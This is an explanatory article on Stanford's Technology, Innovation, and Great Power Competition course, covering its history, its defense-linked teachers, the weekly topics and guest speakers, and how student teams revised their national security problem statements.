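# Stanford's Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition Course

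## What the course is and who runs it

Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition is a ten-week policy course at Stanford University. It covers how commercial technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and private access to space affect great power competition, which is the long-term rivalry between powerful states (here mainly the United States and China). The university's Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation runs the course, which Stanford first offered in fall 2021. Students read, attend lectures and hear guest speakers. They also spend the whole quarter working in a small team on a single national security problem, and much of that work is interviewing people who deal with the problem in government and industry.

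Stanford lists the course as MS&E 296 in Management Science and Engineering, a department of the engineering school, and as INTLPOL 340 in the master's program in International Policy. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur, started it with two colleagues, Joe Felter and Raj Shah. His *Teaching National Security Policy with AI* (2025) describes it as a graduate-level class, but undergraduates have taken it too. In fall 2022, the students ranged from sophomores to fifth-year PhD students and formed nine teams, according to *Stanford Students Pitch Solutions to U.S. National Security Challenges*, a news article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to Blank, the International Policy program required its students to take the course in 2021. The current degree rules would show whether it still does.

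A third code, MS&E 193/293, can cause confusion because it belongs to a separate course, "Technology and National Security". CISAC describes the great power course as building on concepts from that course. There is no sign that 193 later became an undergraduate number for the great power course. For fall 2024, the Stanford Center for Teaching and Learning's *Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition* lists only 296 and 340.

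### From modern war to national power

Blank and Felter had worked together before. Around 2015, they and Pete Newell of the firm BMNT noticed that few of their students considered careers in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. In response, they created Hacking for Defense, a course in which student teams apply start-up methods to problems that those agencies bring to them. The course is still running, and Blank (2026) counts the spring 2026 class as the eleventh in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2026*.

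Early in 2020 the two began to discuss a different kind of class, one that would survey new technologies and show how they become weapons. They recruited Shah, and that September the three started teaching Technology, Innovation and Modern War. Blank introduced it as his first class in a decade that did not follow the lean start-up model. Its main idea was that to win a war with a new technology, a military also needs an operational concept, meaning a worked-out way of fighting with the new weapon. Blank gives the example of the first person to throw a rock at an enemy. Somebody still had to learn how best to throw it, how many throwers to use and when they should let go. The course taught that military innovation has followed the same sequence for centuries. An invention leads to new weapons, soldiers experiment with the weapons and ways of using them, the people who depend on the old systems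 push back, and finally somebody uses the new concept in earnest.

The 2020 syllabus had two sessions a week. The first six sessions covered the history of military innovation, American strategy since the Second World War and how the Pentagon buys technology. The next eight dealt with AI, autonomy, cyber and space. In the last weeks, six teams presented plans for a future war. Two former secretaries of defense, Ash Carter and James Mattis, were scheduled to speak at the first and last sessions. Blank wrote that the teachers wanted to "open source" the class to other universities, and he published summaries of the sessions. He published summaries again the following year, and West Point's Modern War Institute also carried them. Blank's *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition at Stanford* was the first in the institute's series.

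For 2021 the three teachers widened the subject, making weapons one topic among several, and changed the title to match. In *Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition*, Blank explains that the new class would cover how technology shapes all the elements of national power, by which he means a country's influence in the world. The teachers also changed the format, modeling everyone's projects on that of a 2020 team that had interviewed people about a new operational concept for the South China Sea.

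To organize the wider subject they used a piece of government shorthand. DIME is the older acronym, for diplomacy, information, military and economics. In recent years officials have added finance, intelligence and law enforcement, which makes DIME-FIL. The seven instruments are easier to grasp from examples, several of which come from the course itself:

- **Diplomacy:** keeping allies, whose loss Blank counts among the reasons nations decline.
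- **Information:** getting news past the censors of an authoritarian state, which one student team took as its problem.
- **Military:** a new plan for operations in the South China Sea.
- **Economics:** the trade and construction deals of China's Belt and Road program.
- **Finance:** Defense Department loans and loan guarantees to technology companies.
- **Intelligence:** the US Navy's surveillance of ordinary shipping.
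- **Law enforcement:** prosecuting the theft of trade secrets.

The change affected what students could work on. In fall 2022, one team asked how the United States should manage China's dominance in solar panels, a question that did not involve weapons and would have fitted poorly into the 2020 class.

### The Lean method

The other half of the course's design comes from business. Blank's book *The Four Steps to the Epiphany* helped launch the Lean start-up movement, and he has taught the method at Stanford since 2011 in a class called Lean LaunchPad. A founder who follows it starts with written guesses about who the customers are, what problem they have and what they would pay to solve it, rather than a long business plan. The founder then leaves the office to test the guesses in interviews, shows people a rough early version of the product (a "minimum viable product"), and revises or drops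 the idea based on what they say. This cycle repeats quickly and many times. Stanford Report's *AI takes central role in national security classes* contrasts this with methods that rely on complex planning, intuition and "big design up front". In spring 2026, eight teams in the class spoke to 978 potential customers, beneficiaries and regulators, or about 120 per team, according to Blank's *Lean Launch Pad 2026 @ Stanford* (2026).

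In the great power course, the customer becomes a stakeholder, meaning anyone who has the problem, decides on it or would have to carry out the solution. The product becomes a policy proposal. It is debatable how well the method works for policy, and some reasons for doubt come from Eric Volmar, who joined the teaching team in 2024. The next year he gave a talk to Stanford students about entrepreneurship in fields such as quantum computing and aviation. Volmar (2025), in *A New Entrepreneurship Playbook*, places Blank's Lean start-up within a "software playbook" that worked very well for internet companies but fits the new fields badly. "You can't fail fast when working with government," he said, referring to aviation regulators. A bad version of an app sets its maker back a week, whereas a bad regulation or loan program may last for years. This objection applies only partly to the course,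 because students test proposals in conversation before any office adopts them. But an interview can only show whether an official finds an idea plausible, not whether the policy would work. A business eventually finds out whether its product works by trying to sell it.

Blank now has doubts about Lean too, for a different reason. In *AI and Teaching* (Blank, 2026), he writes that every Lean LaunchPad team arrived on the first day of class with what looked like a finished product, built with AI tools. Earlier classes had needed weeks or months to get that far. He told Ethier (2026), in *The Man Who Disrupted Entrepreneurship Education Says AI Just Disrupted Him*, that the method "needs to change", perhaps into some "rapid AI methodology". His evidence is about building products, which is a small part of a policy project. Most of the time in a policy project goes to interviews, which still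 depend on busy people agreeing to talk.

### The Gordian Knot Center

Blank, Felter and Shah set up the center in the fall of 2021, as the renamed course was starting, and moved both the course and Hacking for Defense into it. The center is named for the Gordian knot, a metaphor for an intractable problem. It is part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies and is also tied to the engineering school through Management Science and Engineering.

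The center's first money came from the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps. The office had given Stanford research grants as early as 1946 and had sponsored Hacking for Defense since 2016. Its head at the time, Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, was also listed as a speaker for the 2020 class. Leishman (2021), in *Navy-Backed National Security Innovation Center Opens at Stanford*, describes the center's three activities as education in national security innovation, training for innovators, and "insight, integration and policy outreach". In his announcement, Blank included a fourth aim, to continually produce early prototypes that could prompt solutions to the hardest problems.

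In July 2026 the Gordian Knot Center listed six people on its home page: Felter as director, Volmar as teaching lead, Jack Faherty as program manager, Blank as founding faculty, Professor Michael McFaul as principal investigator, and Professor Riitta Katila as co-principal investigator. Shah was no longer among them. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, ran the Freeman Spogli Institute when the center opened. Colin Kahl runs it now, according to the institute's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026).

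Besides the great power course and Hacking for Defense, the center teaches three other courses. Entrepreneurship Inside Government, which was new in 2025, examines why units that operate like start-ups within government agencies succeed or fail. The others are a class on AI and the future of war, and a seminar on Silicon Valley's relations with the government.

### The teachers and the present state of the course

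Blank and Felter taught every edition from 2021 to 2024 with a third instructor. This was Shah in 2021 and 2022, Mike Brown in 2023 (according to Blank's summary of that year on Digital Podcast), and Volmar in 2024.

All five have worked for or with the Pentagon. Felter is a veteran who later oversaw South Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania at the Defense Department. Shah was managing director of the Defense Innovation Unit, through which the Pentagon contracts with commercial technology companies, and Brown led the unit from 2018 to 2022. Volmar was chief of research at AFWERX, the Air Force's commercial innovation unit, and then chief strategy officer of the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. He had earlier worked at the consultancy Accenture, according to the Gordian Knot Center's *Eric Volmar*. Blank came from business, and HSToday's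 *Steve Blank* describes him as a consultant to the national security establishment on innovation.

Some of them also have commercial interests in the field. Shah and Brown have been partners at Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in companies selling to defense customers. As of November 2025, Volmar had recently joined WebAI, an AI start-up.

The teachers' careers help explain both what the course does well and what it assumes. Teachers with these backgrounds can bring in cabinet-level speakers and get a team's emails answered. They also share the premise that the United States ought to win. The course's full title in 2022 ended with the words "Keeping America's Edge in an Era of Great Power Rivalry", and Blank referred to students "willing to help the country win the Great Power Competition" when he announced the center. The course also largely assumes that government should take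 up commercial technology faster, a policy from which venture investors and start-ups stand to gain. Sometimes a teacher's career is directly linked to the classroom work. In fall 2024, Team OSC studied how much financial risk the Defense Department should accept when it lends to technology companies, which is the business of Volmar's former office. None of this makes the teaching unsound, but someone looking for a detached survey of US–China relations would need other sources as well.

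The fall 2024 edition is the best documented of the recent ones, mainly because the teachers required students to use AI and then wrote about the results. The course ran again in fall 2025. In his November talk, Volmar said that he and Felter were teaching it on Wednesdays from three to six, and that students were working on quantum sensing, extending naval power and defending against drones. He did not mention Blank as a co-teacher, although Blank was helping to lead the center's Silicon Valley seminar that fall, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Science and Technology*.

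In May 2026, the Gordian Knot Center's *National Security Innovation Education* still listed the course as one of five, with the description "Accelerating policy innovation with entrepreneurial approaches". A fall 2026 class is therefore likely, but the most recent class documented publicly was in fall 2025. Anyone planning to enroll would need to confirm the dates and teachers with the center.

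## What is taught each week: topics, readings and speakers

In 2022 and 2023 the teachers split the quarter in two. Weeks 1 to 4 covered theories of how powerful states compete, American strategy documents and China. Weeks 5 to 8 covered semiconductors, space, cyber, AI and machine learning, high-performance computing and biotechnology. Each student wrote a policy memo between the two halves, and the teams presented their projects at the end.

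Blank's summaries of the first eight sessions in 2021 are the best guide to what a session contained. The order was slightly different that year. Russia had its own week, the technology sessions began in week 4, and one covered drones and other autonomous systems. Biotechnology and high-performance computing were added later.

Blank says the reading is five to ten articles a week, but the 2021 lists ranged from ten entries for Russia and for cyber to nineteen for space, not counting optional items. Many entries were short news articles or videos, but one was a whole book. After the first year, Blank planned to separate mandatory and optional readings more clearly, so some students evidently could not tell what they had to read. In fall 2024 the teachers replaced most of the required reading with research using AI tools.

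### Rivalry, strategy and China

The first session introduced great power competition as an idea and as American policy. Students read a history of earlier eras of rivalry, Matthew Kroenig's book on rivalry between democracies and autocracies, and Stephen Kotkin's essay "Realist World". Realism is the theory that states compete for power and security because no higher authority protects them. The official documents included the summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets the military's priorities, and the introduction to the National Security Strategy, which covers broader security concerns. According to the lecture, these documents shifted the United States from counterterrorism toward competition with Russia and China. The guest was James Mattis, who had led that shift as secretary of defense.

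For the second session, on China, students read several Communist Party texts in translation. One was a speech Xi Jinping gave on January 5, 2013, which the party kept secret until 2019. The teachers told students to read it alongside a *New York Times* column about China that Nicholas Kristof wrote the same day. This lets newcomers compare what a well-informed outsider wrote with what China's leader was telling his own party.

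The speakers were Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor, and Matt Turpin, a former China director at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. The discussion questions were open-ended, such as which of the Chinese Communist Party's goals are compatible with American interests, but Blank's conclusions were much firmer. He wrote that Americans had been "terribly naïve" to hope that trade would make China freer, and that China had spent decades trying to overturn the American-led international order and replace it with a "neo-totalitarian model".

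Week 3 turned to Russia. Michael McFaul spoke, and the reading list included two of his articles. Students also read John Mearsheimer, who blames the West for most of the 2014 Ukraine crisis, a position Blank calls contrarian. The session also covered North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups.

### Semiconductors and the midterm memo

The semiconductor session was the most practical of the early ones. The teachers explained that five companies supply most of the equipment for making chips, and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads in making advanced logic chips. More than half of the 29 chip factories due to start construction in 2021–22 were in China and Taiwan. TSMC's planned factory in Arizona would account for only 2 percent of the company's capacity. Students were then asked whether, as TSMC's chairman, they saw China more as a competitor or as a customer, and what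 they would do first about chips as the White House official in charge of technology strategy.

The class also discussed how officials choose which problem to address. With chips, the problem could be that China obtains American technology at all, or that it builds the technology into weapons. Possible responses included export controls and stricter review of foreign investment.

This led into the midterm, for which each student worked alone and wrote a 2,000-word policy memo from the perspective of a policymaker. The first part described how a competitor of the United States was using one specific technology, such as semiconductors, AI or cyber, against American interests. The second part proposed a response. In 2022 Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, reviewed the memos, according to Blank. A student who concluded that the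 competitor's use of the technology was harmless, or that the United States had provoked it, would have had trouble answering the question as set.

### Artificial intelligence and machine learning

The fifth session of 2021 covered AI and machine learning (Blank, 2021). In machine learning, a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Students watched two introductory online videos, one on machine learning by Andrew Ng and one on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig was optional. These materials may be enough to follow a policy discussion, but they would not prepare a newcomer to judge a contractor's claims about a system.

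The other readings fell under four main headings:

- **The arms race, "fact or fiction?"** Four pieces, among them Kai-Fu Lee on why China can develop AI faster than the United States and Paul Scharre's "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory".
- **China's strategy.** Testimony by Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner to a commission that advises Congress on China, and a study of the Chinese military's use of AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
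- **Russia's strategy.** One long report from the Center for Naval Analyses.
- **American strategy.** Six official documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden years, including the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

Before class, each student wrote about 100 words on either whether "arms race" is the right way to understand competition in AI or whether the United States can learn from China's strategy. The answers counted toward the participation grade.

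Two serving defense officials and one former official spoke. Mike Brown, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, argued that the Pentagon no longer leads in technology. Defense work fell from 36 percent of the world's research and development to 4 percent over the fifty years to 2021. Facebook, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple together spent $70.5 billion on research, eleven times the $6.2 billion that the largest defense contractors spent. Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the center, which was the Pentagon's main office for AI at the time. Jacqueline Tame, the center's former acting deputy director, had created its Gamechanger tool, which let defense officials search the tens of thousands of laws, policies and regulations they work under. These sit on different networks and change almost daily. An official could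 search all of them by typing an ordinary question, such as whether they had the authority to do something.

The discussion opened with a claim by Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, that the United States had already lost the AI battle to China. Blank does not record what the class decided. His own, more modest lessons were that China and Russia had made AI a national priority and that companies and universities, rather than the Defense Department, were doing most of the advanced work. Brown's figures support the second point but provide little evidence for or against Chaillan's claim, because they compare the American military with American companies. If those companies lead the field, the United States could be far ahead of China even if its military is slow to buy from them.

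The teachers also asked how AI would affect each instrument of national power. Their examples were faked videos, automatic reading of satellite photographs, battle planning, cyberattacks, cyber defense and predicting when equipment will need repair. The session took place a year before ChatGPT's release, so anyone copying it would have to replace most of the material on what AI can do, though the question about the arms race is less dated.

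### Autonomy, space, cyber and biotechnology

The session on autonomy had seven speakers, the most of any session that fall. Blank reports in *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition at Stanford, Part 3* that six came from the Navy or elsewhere in the Defense Department, and the seventh was the chief engineer of Anduril, which sells autonomous systems to the military. Students read about the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan's drones dominated the battlefield. One lesson was that countries such as Turkey and Israel had already spread drones good enough to win a war.

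In the space session, General John Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force, explained how much the military and the civilian economy depend on satellites. Blank's *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition at Stanford, Part 4* lists lasers, jamming, cyberattacks and missiles as the ways China and Russia could disable satellites.

The last topic was cyber. Students worked through a business school case on the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax and read about Stuxnet, the first known digital weapon. The speaker was Michael Sulmeyer, an adviser at US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. Sulmeyer had written that the United States was too concerned with deterring attackers and should instead disrupt their ability to attack, for example by erasing their computers. Cyber Command calls its version of this "persistent engagement",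 which means confronting opponents continually and as close as possible to where their attacks begin. The main reading on the policy was an article by Sulmeyer and the command's head, General Paul Nakasone.

Pottinger, McFaul and Raymond had also written some of the reading for their own sessions, so students had a rare chance to question an author in person. But on cyber in particular, students heard about a disputed policy mostly from people who had made it.

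By 2022, the course had added biotechnology, and Drew Endy, a Stanford professor who heads the BioBricks Foundation, spoke on synthetic biology that year. In 2023, biotechnology had four speakers, more than any other technology.

### Who came to speak in 2022 and 2023

The next two editions kept the same mixture of guests. The table shows the main speakers whom Blank names for each subject.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 |
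|---|---|---|
| National security in general | James Mattis; Nand Mulchandani and Andy Makridis of the CIA | Mattis |
| China | None named | Matt Pottinger; Rep. Mike Gallagher, chair of the House committee on China; scholars Elizabeth Economy and Tai Ming Cheung; Jia Qingguo of Peking University |
| Semiconductors | Ronnie Chatterji, White House coordinator for the CHIPS Act; Om Nalamasu of Applied Materials | Larry Diamond of the Hoover Institution |
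| AI | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, former head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Shanahan; Jared Dunnmon of the Defense Innovation Unit; Anshu Roy of Rhombus AI |
| Space and commercial technology | Mike Brown; Brig. Gen. Bucky Butow | Doug Beck of the Defense Innovation Unit; author Chris Brose |
| Cyber | None named | Anne Neuberger, deputy national security advisor for cyber |
| Biotechnology | Drew Endy | Ed You of the FBI; Deborah Rosenblum of the Defense Department; Joe DeSimone of Stanford; a Navy biologist |
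| Closing talk | Eric Schmidt, former chairman of Google | H.R. McMaster, former national security advisor |

This list is exceptional for a student who wants to work in government. Most of the guests had held senior positions in the White House, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and most of the others ran or advised technology companies. Blank's lists for 2021 to 2023 do not include anyone from an arms control or human rights organization, an allied government, or an AI safety group. They also omit the American scholars on the 2021 reading list who dispute the idea of great power competition. His 2023 list gives only highlights, so he may have left someone out, but the pattern holds over three years.

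The exception is Jia Qingguo, a Peking University professor who gave a Chinese view in 2023. Blank calls him a "Member of the Standing Committee of the Central Committee of China", which would suggest a place near the top of the Communist Party, but this appears to be a mistake. According to Caixin Global, Jia sat on the Standing Committee of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Blank's wording may come from another of Jia's posts, since Peking University's *JIA Qingguo* also lists him on the Standing Committee of the Central Committee of the China Democratic League, one of the small parties that the Communist Party permits. He was a visiting scholar at Stanford in 2022–23, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Qingguo Jia*.

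Blank does not report what Jia told the class, but Jia's published views from that time are very different from the conclusions of the 2021 China session. In the article summaries on China-US Focus's *Jia Qingguo* page, he describes the existing international order as flawed but better than any alternative, and complains that Americans have demonized China. Neither a member of an official advisory body, like Jia, nor a former American official is a neutral witness to China's intentions.

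### Is rivalry the right frame?

The teachers base their case for the course on American neglect. Blank argues that the United States was the only superpower for 25 years and ignored the threats from China and a rearming Russia. It fought terrorists, moved its factories to China and watched while others took its intellectual property. Congress, lobbyists and contractors protected old weapons from new ideas. Nations decline, he writes, when they lose allies, economic strength or interest in the world, when they fall into internal conflict, or when their militaries miss a change in technology. He thinks one could argue that all of this has happened or is happening to the United States. He sees the stakes as whether states will live under common rules or under the coercion of autocracies. Felter similarly says in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI-augmented Class Tackles National Security Challenges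 of the Future* that America has to be competitive in all these fields if it is to remain "a force for good in the world".

In 2021, the first week's readings included two pieces critical of the idea of great power competition, Emma Ashford's "Great Power Competition is a Recipe for Disaster" and an article by Michael Mazarr arguing that the term does not describe the present world. One discussion question was about the risks of treating relations with China or Russia as a competition that involves the whole government, and another was about the risks of not doing so.

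Michael Swaine makes a fuller version of the criticism in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026). His main complaint is that strategic competition has no end point. Washington measures success by deployments, alliances, export controls and tariffs, Beijing responds in kind, and neither can say what stable relationship this should produce. He expects recurring crises, possibly a war over Taiwan, and less cooperation on common dangers, including those from AI. He illustrates his argument with a crisis simulation from the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure the Chinese team, but the Chinese players thought the ship was now better placed to attack. The example shows how easily each side can misread the other, but not that the idea of competition caused the misreading.

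Duck of Minerva's *What to Do About Clausewitz* (2024), an essay on an international relations blog, is harsher about the experts themselves. Many security scholars and officials moved straight from twenty years of failed counterinsurgency to great power competition without accounting for the failure, and the essay questions why anyone should trust their judgment now. Their record is a reason to demand good evidence from them, but it does not make them wrong about China.

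Swaine concedes that the competitive approach has strengthened deterrence, and the best reply to him starts there. If China's leaders do want to overturn the present order, one-sided restraint could invite the war he fears. Blank also expected coexistence with China to involve cooperation, if the United States and its allies showed resolve, and he later cited Russia's war in Ukraine as evidence that the danger was real. But Swaine wants verifiable limits on both sides, and none of the eight sessions in 2021 was about how rivals negotiate such limits or manage a crisis. The syllabus is therefore stronger on why the United States should compete than on how the competition could end safely. Official language has also shifted. Swaine notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy says the United States does not seek to "dominate" or "humiliate" China, even though it still calls for a strong military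 defense along the island chain off China's coast. An updated week 1 would need to include that strategy alongside the older documents.

The 2021 readings on AI have the same slant. They present AI mainly as a source of national power, and the dangers they cover are mostly things an enemy might do with it. No heading on the AI reading list is about accidents or safety. The session on autonomy a week later came closest to those subjects. It included an article on drones and escalation in war games, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute that warns about small autonomous weapons. The speakers that day also discussed ethics, including how ethical limits affect America's ability to compete.

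CSET (2021), a report published two months before the course began, covers the subject more fully. It warns that seeing AI as a simple race can mislead American strategists, because that view leaves out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that come with adopting the technology. An instructor could add the report to the arms race readings without changing the rest of the session.

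## How a student team carries out a policy project

In 2020 the teachers expected each team to write a midterm paper and a final paper. The team that proposed a new operational concept for the South China Sea also interviewed people, and its project became the model for later classes. Blank wrote in 2021 that the idea had "caught fire", but he did not name anyone in the military who had adopted it.

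When the teachers gave every team such a project in 2021, they were also testing their guess that a lecture class could produce more than they put into it if students checked what they had learned with people outside the university.

### From forming a team to the final paper

The procedure has stayed much the same since 2021, though the details vary from year to year.

1. Students form teams in the first two weeks. Teams had four to six members in 2023, and three or four in 2024.
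2. The team chooses a problem that a US government agency faces. In 2022 the nine teams had more than 20 draft problem statements to start from, on subjects as different as energy scarcity and research collaboration in AI, according to CISAC's *Stanford Students Pitch Solutions to U.S. National Security Challenges to Government Officials*. By 2024 government sponsors were supplying the problems.
3. The team writes down its hypotheses about the problem and about how a commercial technology could help the United States use one of its instruments of national power.
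4. Members interview stakeholders in government, industry and universities. From 2021 to 2023 the expected number was at least 20 per team, or two to three a week.
5. While the interviews continue, the team drafts a rough solution, which may be a policy, a piece of software or a device. People's reactions to the draft show whether the team has understood the problem and what solving it would take.
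6. The team reports on its progress, and the teachers criticize the work. In 2024 teams presented slides every week.
7. When the interviews contradict the problem statement, the team rewrites it.
8. In the last class the team presents its "lessons learned". In 2023 it had ten minutes to explain where it started, where it ended and what changed its mind along the way.
9. The team writes a paper together. The length was 3,000 to 5,000 words in 2021 and 2022, and 3,000 words in 2023, when the teachers wanted it to concentrate on recommendations and how to carry them out quickly.

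Blank argues that students need the interviews because even the smartest person in a building is unlikely to have all the facts inside it. He wants students to find out whether they are working on the real problem or only a symptom of it.

Twenty interviews is few for the Lean method, since Lean LaunchPad teams recently averaged about 120. Officials are harder to reach than potential customers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the small number matters when a team changes its question late, because a team that rewrites its problem statement in week 7 may have held 15 of its 20 interviews about its old question. Anyone copying the course could ask teams to report how many interviews they have held since the last rewrite.

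### Team ShortCircuit

ShortCircuit, a team in the 2021 class, first defined its problem as US chip buyers' heavy reliance on TSMC, which would leave them badly exposed if China invaded Taiwan or other fighting broke out in the region. According to Blank, in its final problem statement the team asked how the federal government could use education and innovation programs to build up the American chip workforce and make the industry more competitive.

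One could lead to the other. If the danger is that chips come from Taiwan, an obvious response is to make more of them at home. But chip factories need engineers and technicians as well as money and machines, so a plan to build them can fail for lack of people.

Some of the team's research took place on campus. The Gordian Knot Center names five students from the class who worked on a domestic semiconductor strategy. They were almost certainly ShortCircuit, the only chip team on Blank's list for that year. Three of the five were master's students in international policy. One of them, Mikk Raud, said he went to the engineering quad many times to talk to technical professors he would never have met otherwise.

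The final question is easier to act on than the first statement because it assigns the federal government a job and suggests two ways to do it, while the first statement described a danger but didn't specify who should reduce it. But the final question also addresses a different problem, the labor shortage. Training an engineer takes years, and an invasion could cut off the supply of chips at once. A government that solved the labor shortage would still need to know what to do in the first months of a war, such as which chips to stockpile and who should get them.

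It also matters who pointed the team toward workers. Professors who train engineers are well placed to notice a shortage of them, but may overrate its importance. Chipmakers would be better sources. If a student asked them what was delaying their factories, without suggesting an answer, and they put labor near the top, that would be good evidence that the team was right to change its question.

### Fourteen questions and how they changed

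Blank published the first and final problem statements of seven teams in 2021 and of seven of the nine teams in 2022. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Year | Team | First problem | Final problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Army Venture Capital | Public venture capital works poorly with dual-use companies | The Defense Department needs better ways to fund mid-stage dual-use companies |
| 2021 | Conflicted Capital | Chinese investment in US start-ups is a military threat and hard to track | The threat continues but is fairly small, and investors can help by shunning known sources |
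| 2021 | Aurora | Using cyber capabilities to give people in China an open internet | Supporting Hong Kong residents' rights without exposing them to prosecution |
| 2021 | ShortCircuit | Dependence on TSMC | Too few American semiconductor workers |
| 2021 | Drone | Taiwan needs a cheap defense against drones | Taiwan needs a command system that would survive an invasion |
| 2021 | Apollo | The Space Force needs skilled buyers of commercial technology | The Space Force lacks rapid launch, which private companies could provide |
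| 2021 | Catena | China's cryptocurrency ban is an opportunity for the United States | Australia depends too much on trade with China |
| 2022 | Climate Change | Which technologies and financial ties would limit climate change | How to manage China's dominance in solar panels |
| 2022 | Networks | Getting around internet censorship in authoritarian states | Keeping Taiwan connected before a possible invasion |
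| 2022 | Acquisition | The Pentagon takes up new technology too slowly | Using other kinds of funding to deliver technology in under five years |
| 2022 | Wargames | Quickly exploring new uses for existing weapons | AI could improve wargames, but few people use it |
| 2022 | Disinformation | Disinformation is a threat | No agency owns the problem, and agencies do not coordinate |
| 2022 | Quantum Technology | China plans to spend ten times as much as the United States | Too few people know about careers in quantum technology |
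| 2022 | Lithium-Ion Batteries | Production is centered in China | China controls the processing of the materials |

A team's problem often gets deeper during the project, but it usually doesn't get bigger. Blank described it differently in each of his reports on these classes, writing that every team's problem had turned into "something bigger, deeper and much more interesting". The climate team narrowed its subject from the whole planet to solar panels, and Army Venture Capital narrowed its subject to companies at one stage of growth.

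Several other teams looked for what was blocking a solution. The Disinformation team made the clearest improvement of this kind. Its first statement was only an assertion, and nobody could have said what would answer it. The final version identifies specific failures that an official could check for, including unclear rules for working with private companies.

The Quantum Technology team is a more doubtful case. It started with the problem of a tenfold gap in planned government spending and ended with the problem that students do not know about quantum careers. Better recruiting might help the industry, but it would not close a gap of that size. The team may have learned that money was not the main obstacle. If so, this was its most important finding, but the final statement omits it. Like ShortCircuit, the team ended with a problem about education and recruitment. A university has many people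 to interview on that subject and few who would object to the answer.

Aurora shifted its focus from China to Hong Kong, and Networks moved from authoritarian states in general to Taiwan. The Aurora team took particular care with this change, adding the risk that people who received American help could be prosecuted as foreign agents under Hong Kong's National Security Law. Catena more or less started again, and its final question, about Australian trade, has almost nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

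Conflicted Capital is unusual because the team concluded that its problem was smaller than it had thought. This is a good sign for the method, since students who have spent ten weeks studying a threat have every reason to call it serious. But the team had assumed that Chinese money in venture capital is hard to see. If so, interviews may have missed much of it, because investors and founders who take such money have little reason to tell a student. The finding would be much stronger if the team had also checked investment records. The paper's remedy, voluntary shunning, also depends on people's willingness to cooperate, since it works best on investors already willing to be careful.

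The Acquisition team's question changed less than most. The team still wanted the Pentagon to get new technology faster, but it had settled on using alternative funding alongside the normal procurement process, with a five-year limit. This makes the result easier to test, but it also assumes that funding is the obstacle. A reader who thinks that testing or security approvals cause most of the delay would want the team to support that assumption first. Interviews would be good evidence if people in different jobs had independently identified funding as the obstacle.

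Changing the question does not necessarily improve it. By Blank's account every team changed its problem, so change alone cannot distinguish good projects from bad. The final presentation also encourages change, because a team whose first guess was right would have little to say about what it learned, even though it might have the best policy. A more useful test is whether solving the final problem would noticeably reduce the first one. If it would not, the team should explain why the first problem no longer matters.

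### The AI projects of 2022 and 2023

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make the decisions of commanders or political leaders. The Wargames team first wanted a quick way to try out new uses for weapons the United States already has. By the end of the project, it was asking why strategic wargames made so little use of AI and machine learning, and what could be done about it.

This turned a question about strategy into one about adoption. In its final statement, the team assumed that wargames would benefit from more AI, but there can be good reasons for low use. Players may not trust a program's advice or be able to tell why it recommends a move, and an organizer who removed the practical obstacles without addressing those doubts could make the games worse. A new team studying the subject could start by asking people who run wargames what they had tried and why they stopped.

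In 2023, two of the eight teams worked on AI. Precision Match studied AI for Defense Department operations, and another team studied open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify. Blank links to Precision Match's presentation and to a summary of the other team's, but he gives no problem statements for that year, so his report does not show how either team's question changed.

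A reader who commented on his post agreed with the Precision Match team's takeaways. The reader wrote that small groups across the government were already applying machine learning, but that few of their tools spread because of "ATOs" (authorizations to operate), the security approvals a government system needs before people can use it. The reader thought some caution was healthy but wanted a faster process. If the team had reached the same view, then like the Wargames team, it saw the main difficulty as getting organizations to use AI rather than building it. Guest speakers from the Pentagon had been telling the class the same thing since 2021. This could mean that the speakers were right, or that students mostly interviewed people who shared the speakers' outlook.

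### Blunt feedback, split reviews and the fixes

Projects can fail for ordinary reasons. In 2024, one team could not reach its sponsor for the first two weeks of the ten-week course. Other teams, like the climate team, start with a problem too large for the time they have and must narrow it.

The teachers respond bluntly to weak work. One student in 2021 warned others that Blank "can be harsh and aggressive", but compared him to a rude doctor who saves lives. The student claimed to have learned more from answering one of Blank's unexpected questions in class than from three quarters of applied math. The student also advised future students to start early and not to draw cartoons on their final slides, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff might be watching. This kind of questioning suits students who enjoy defending an idea in public, but may suit others much less.

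Reviews of the 2021 class were sharply divided. One student called it a "MUST TAKE", and another described it as one of the best courses at Stanford. Others called it "a complete waste of time" and "the worst class I took at Stanford". Blank deserves credit for publishing the bad reviews with the good ones, but he did not say how many there were of each, so readers can't tell whether the unhappy students were a handful or a large minority.

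He accepted that some of the complaints were valid and listed changes for the next year. The teachers would warn students about the workload and the unusual format before they enrolled. They would also sort out the reading lists, explain the purpose of each session, and connect the speakers more closely to the projects. Weekly office hours would become mandatory so that every team got regular advice from the first week.

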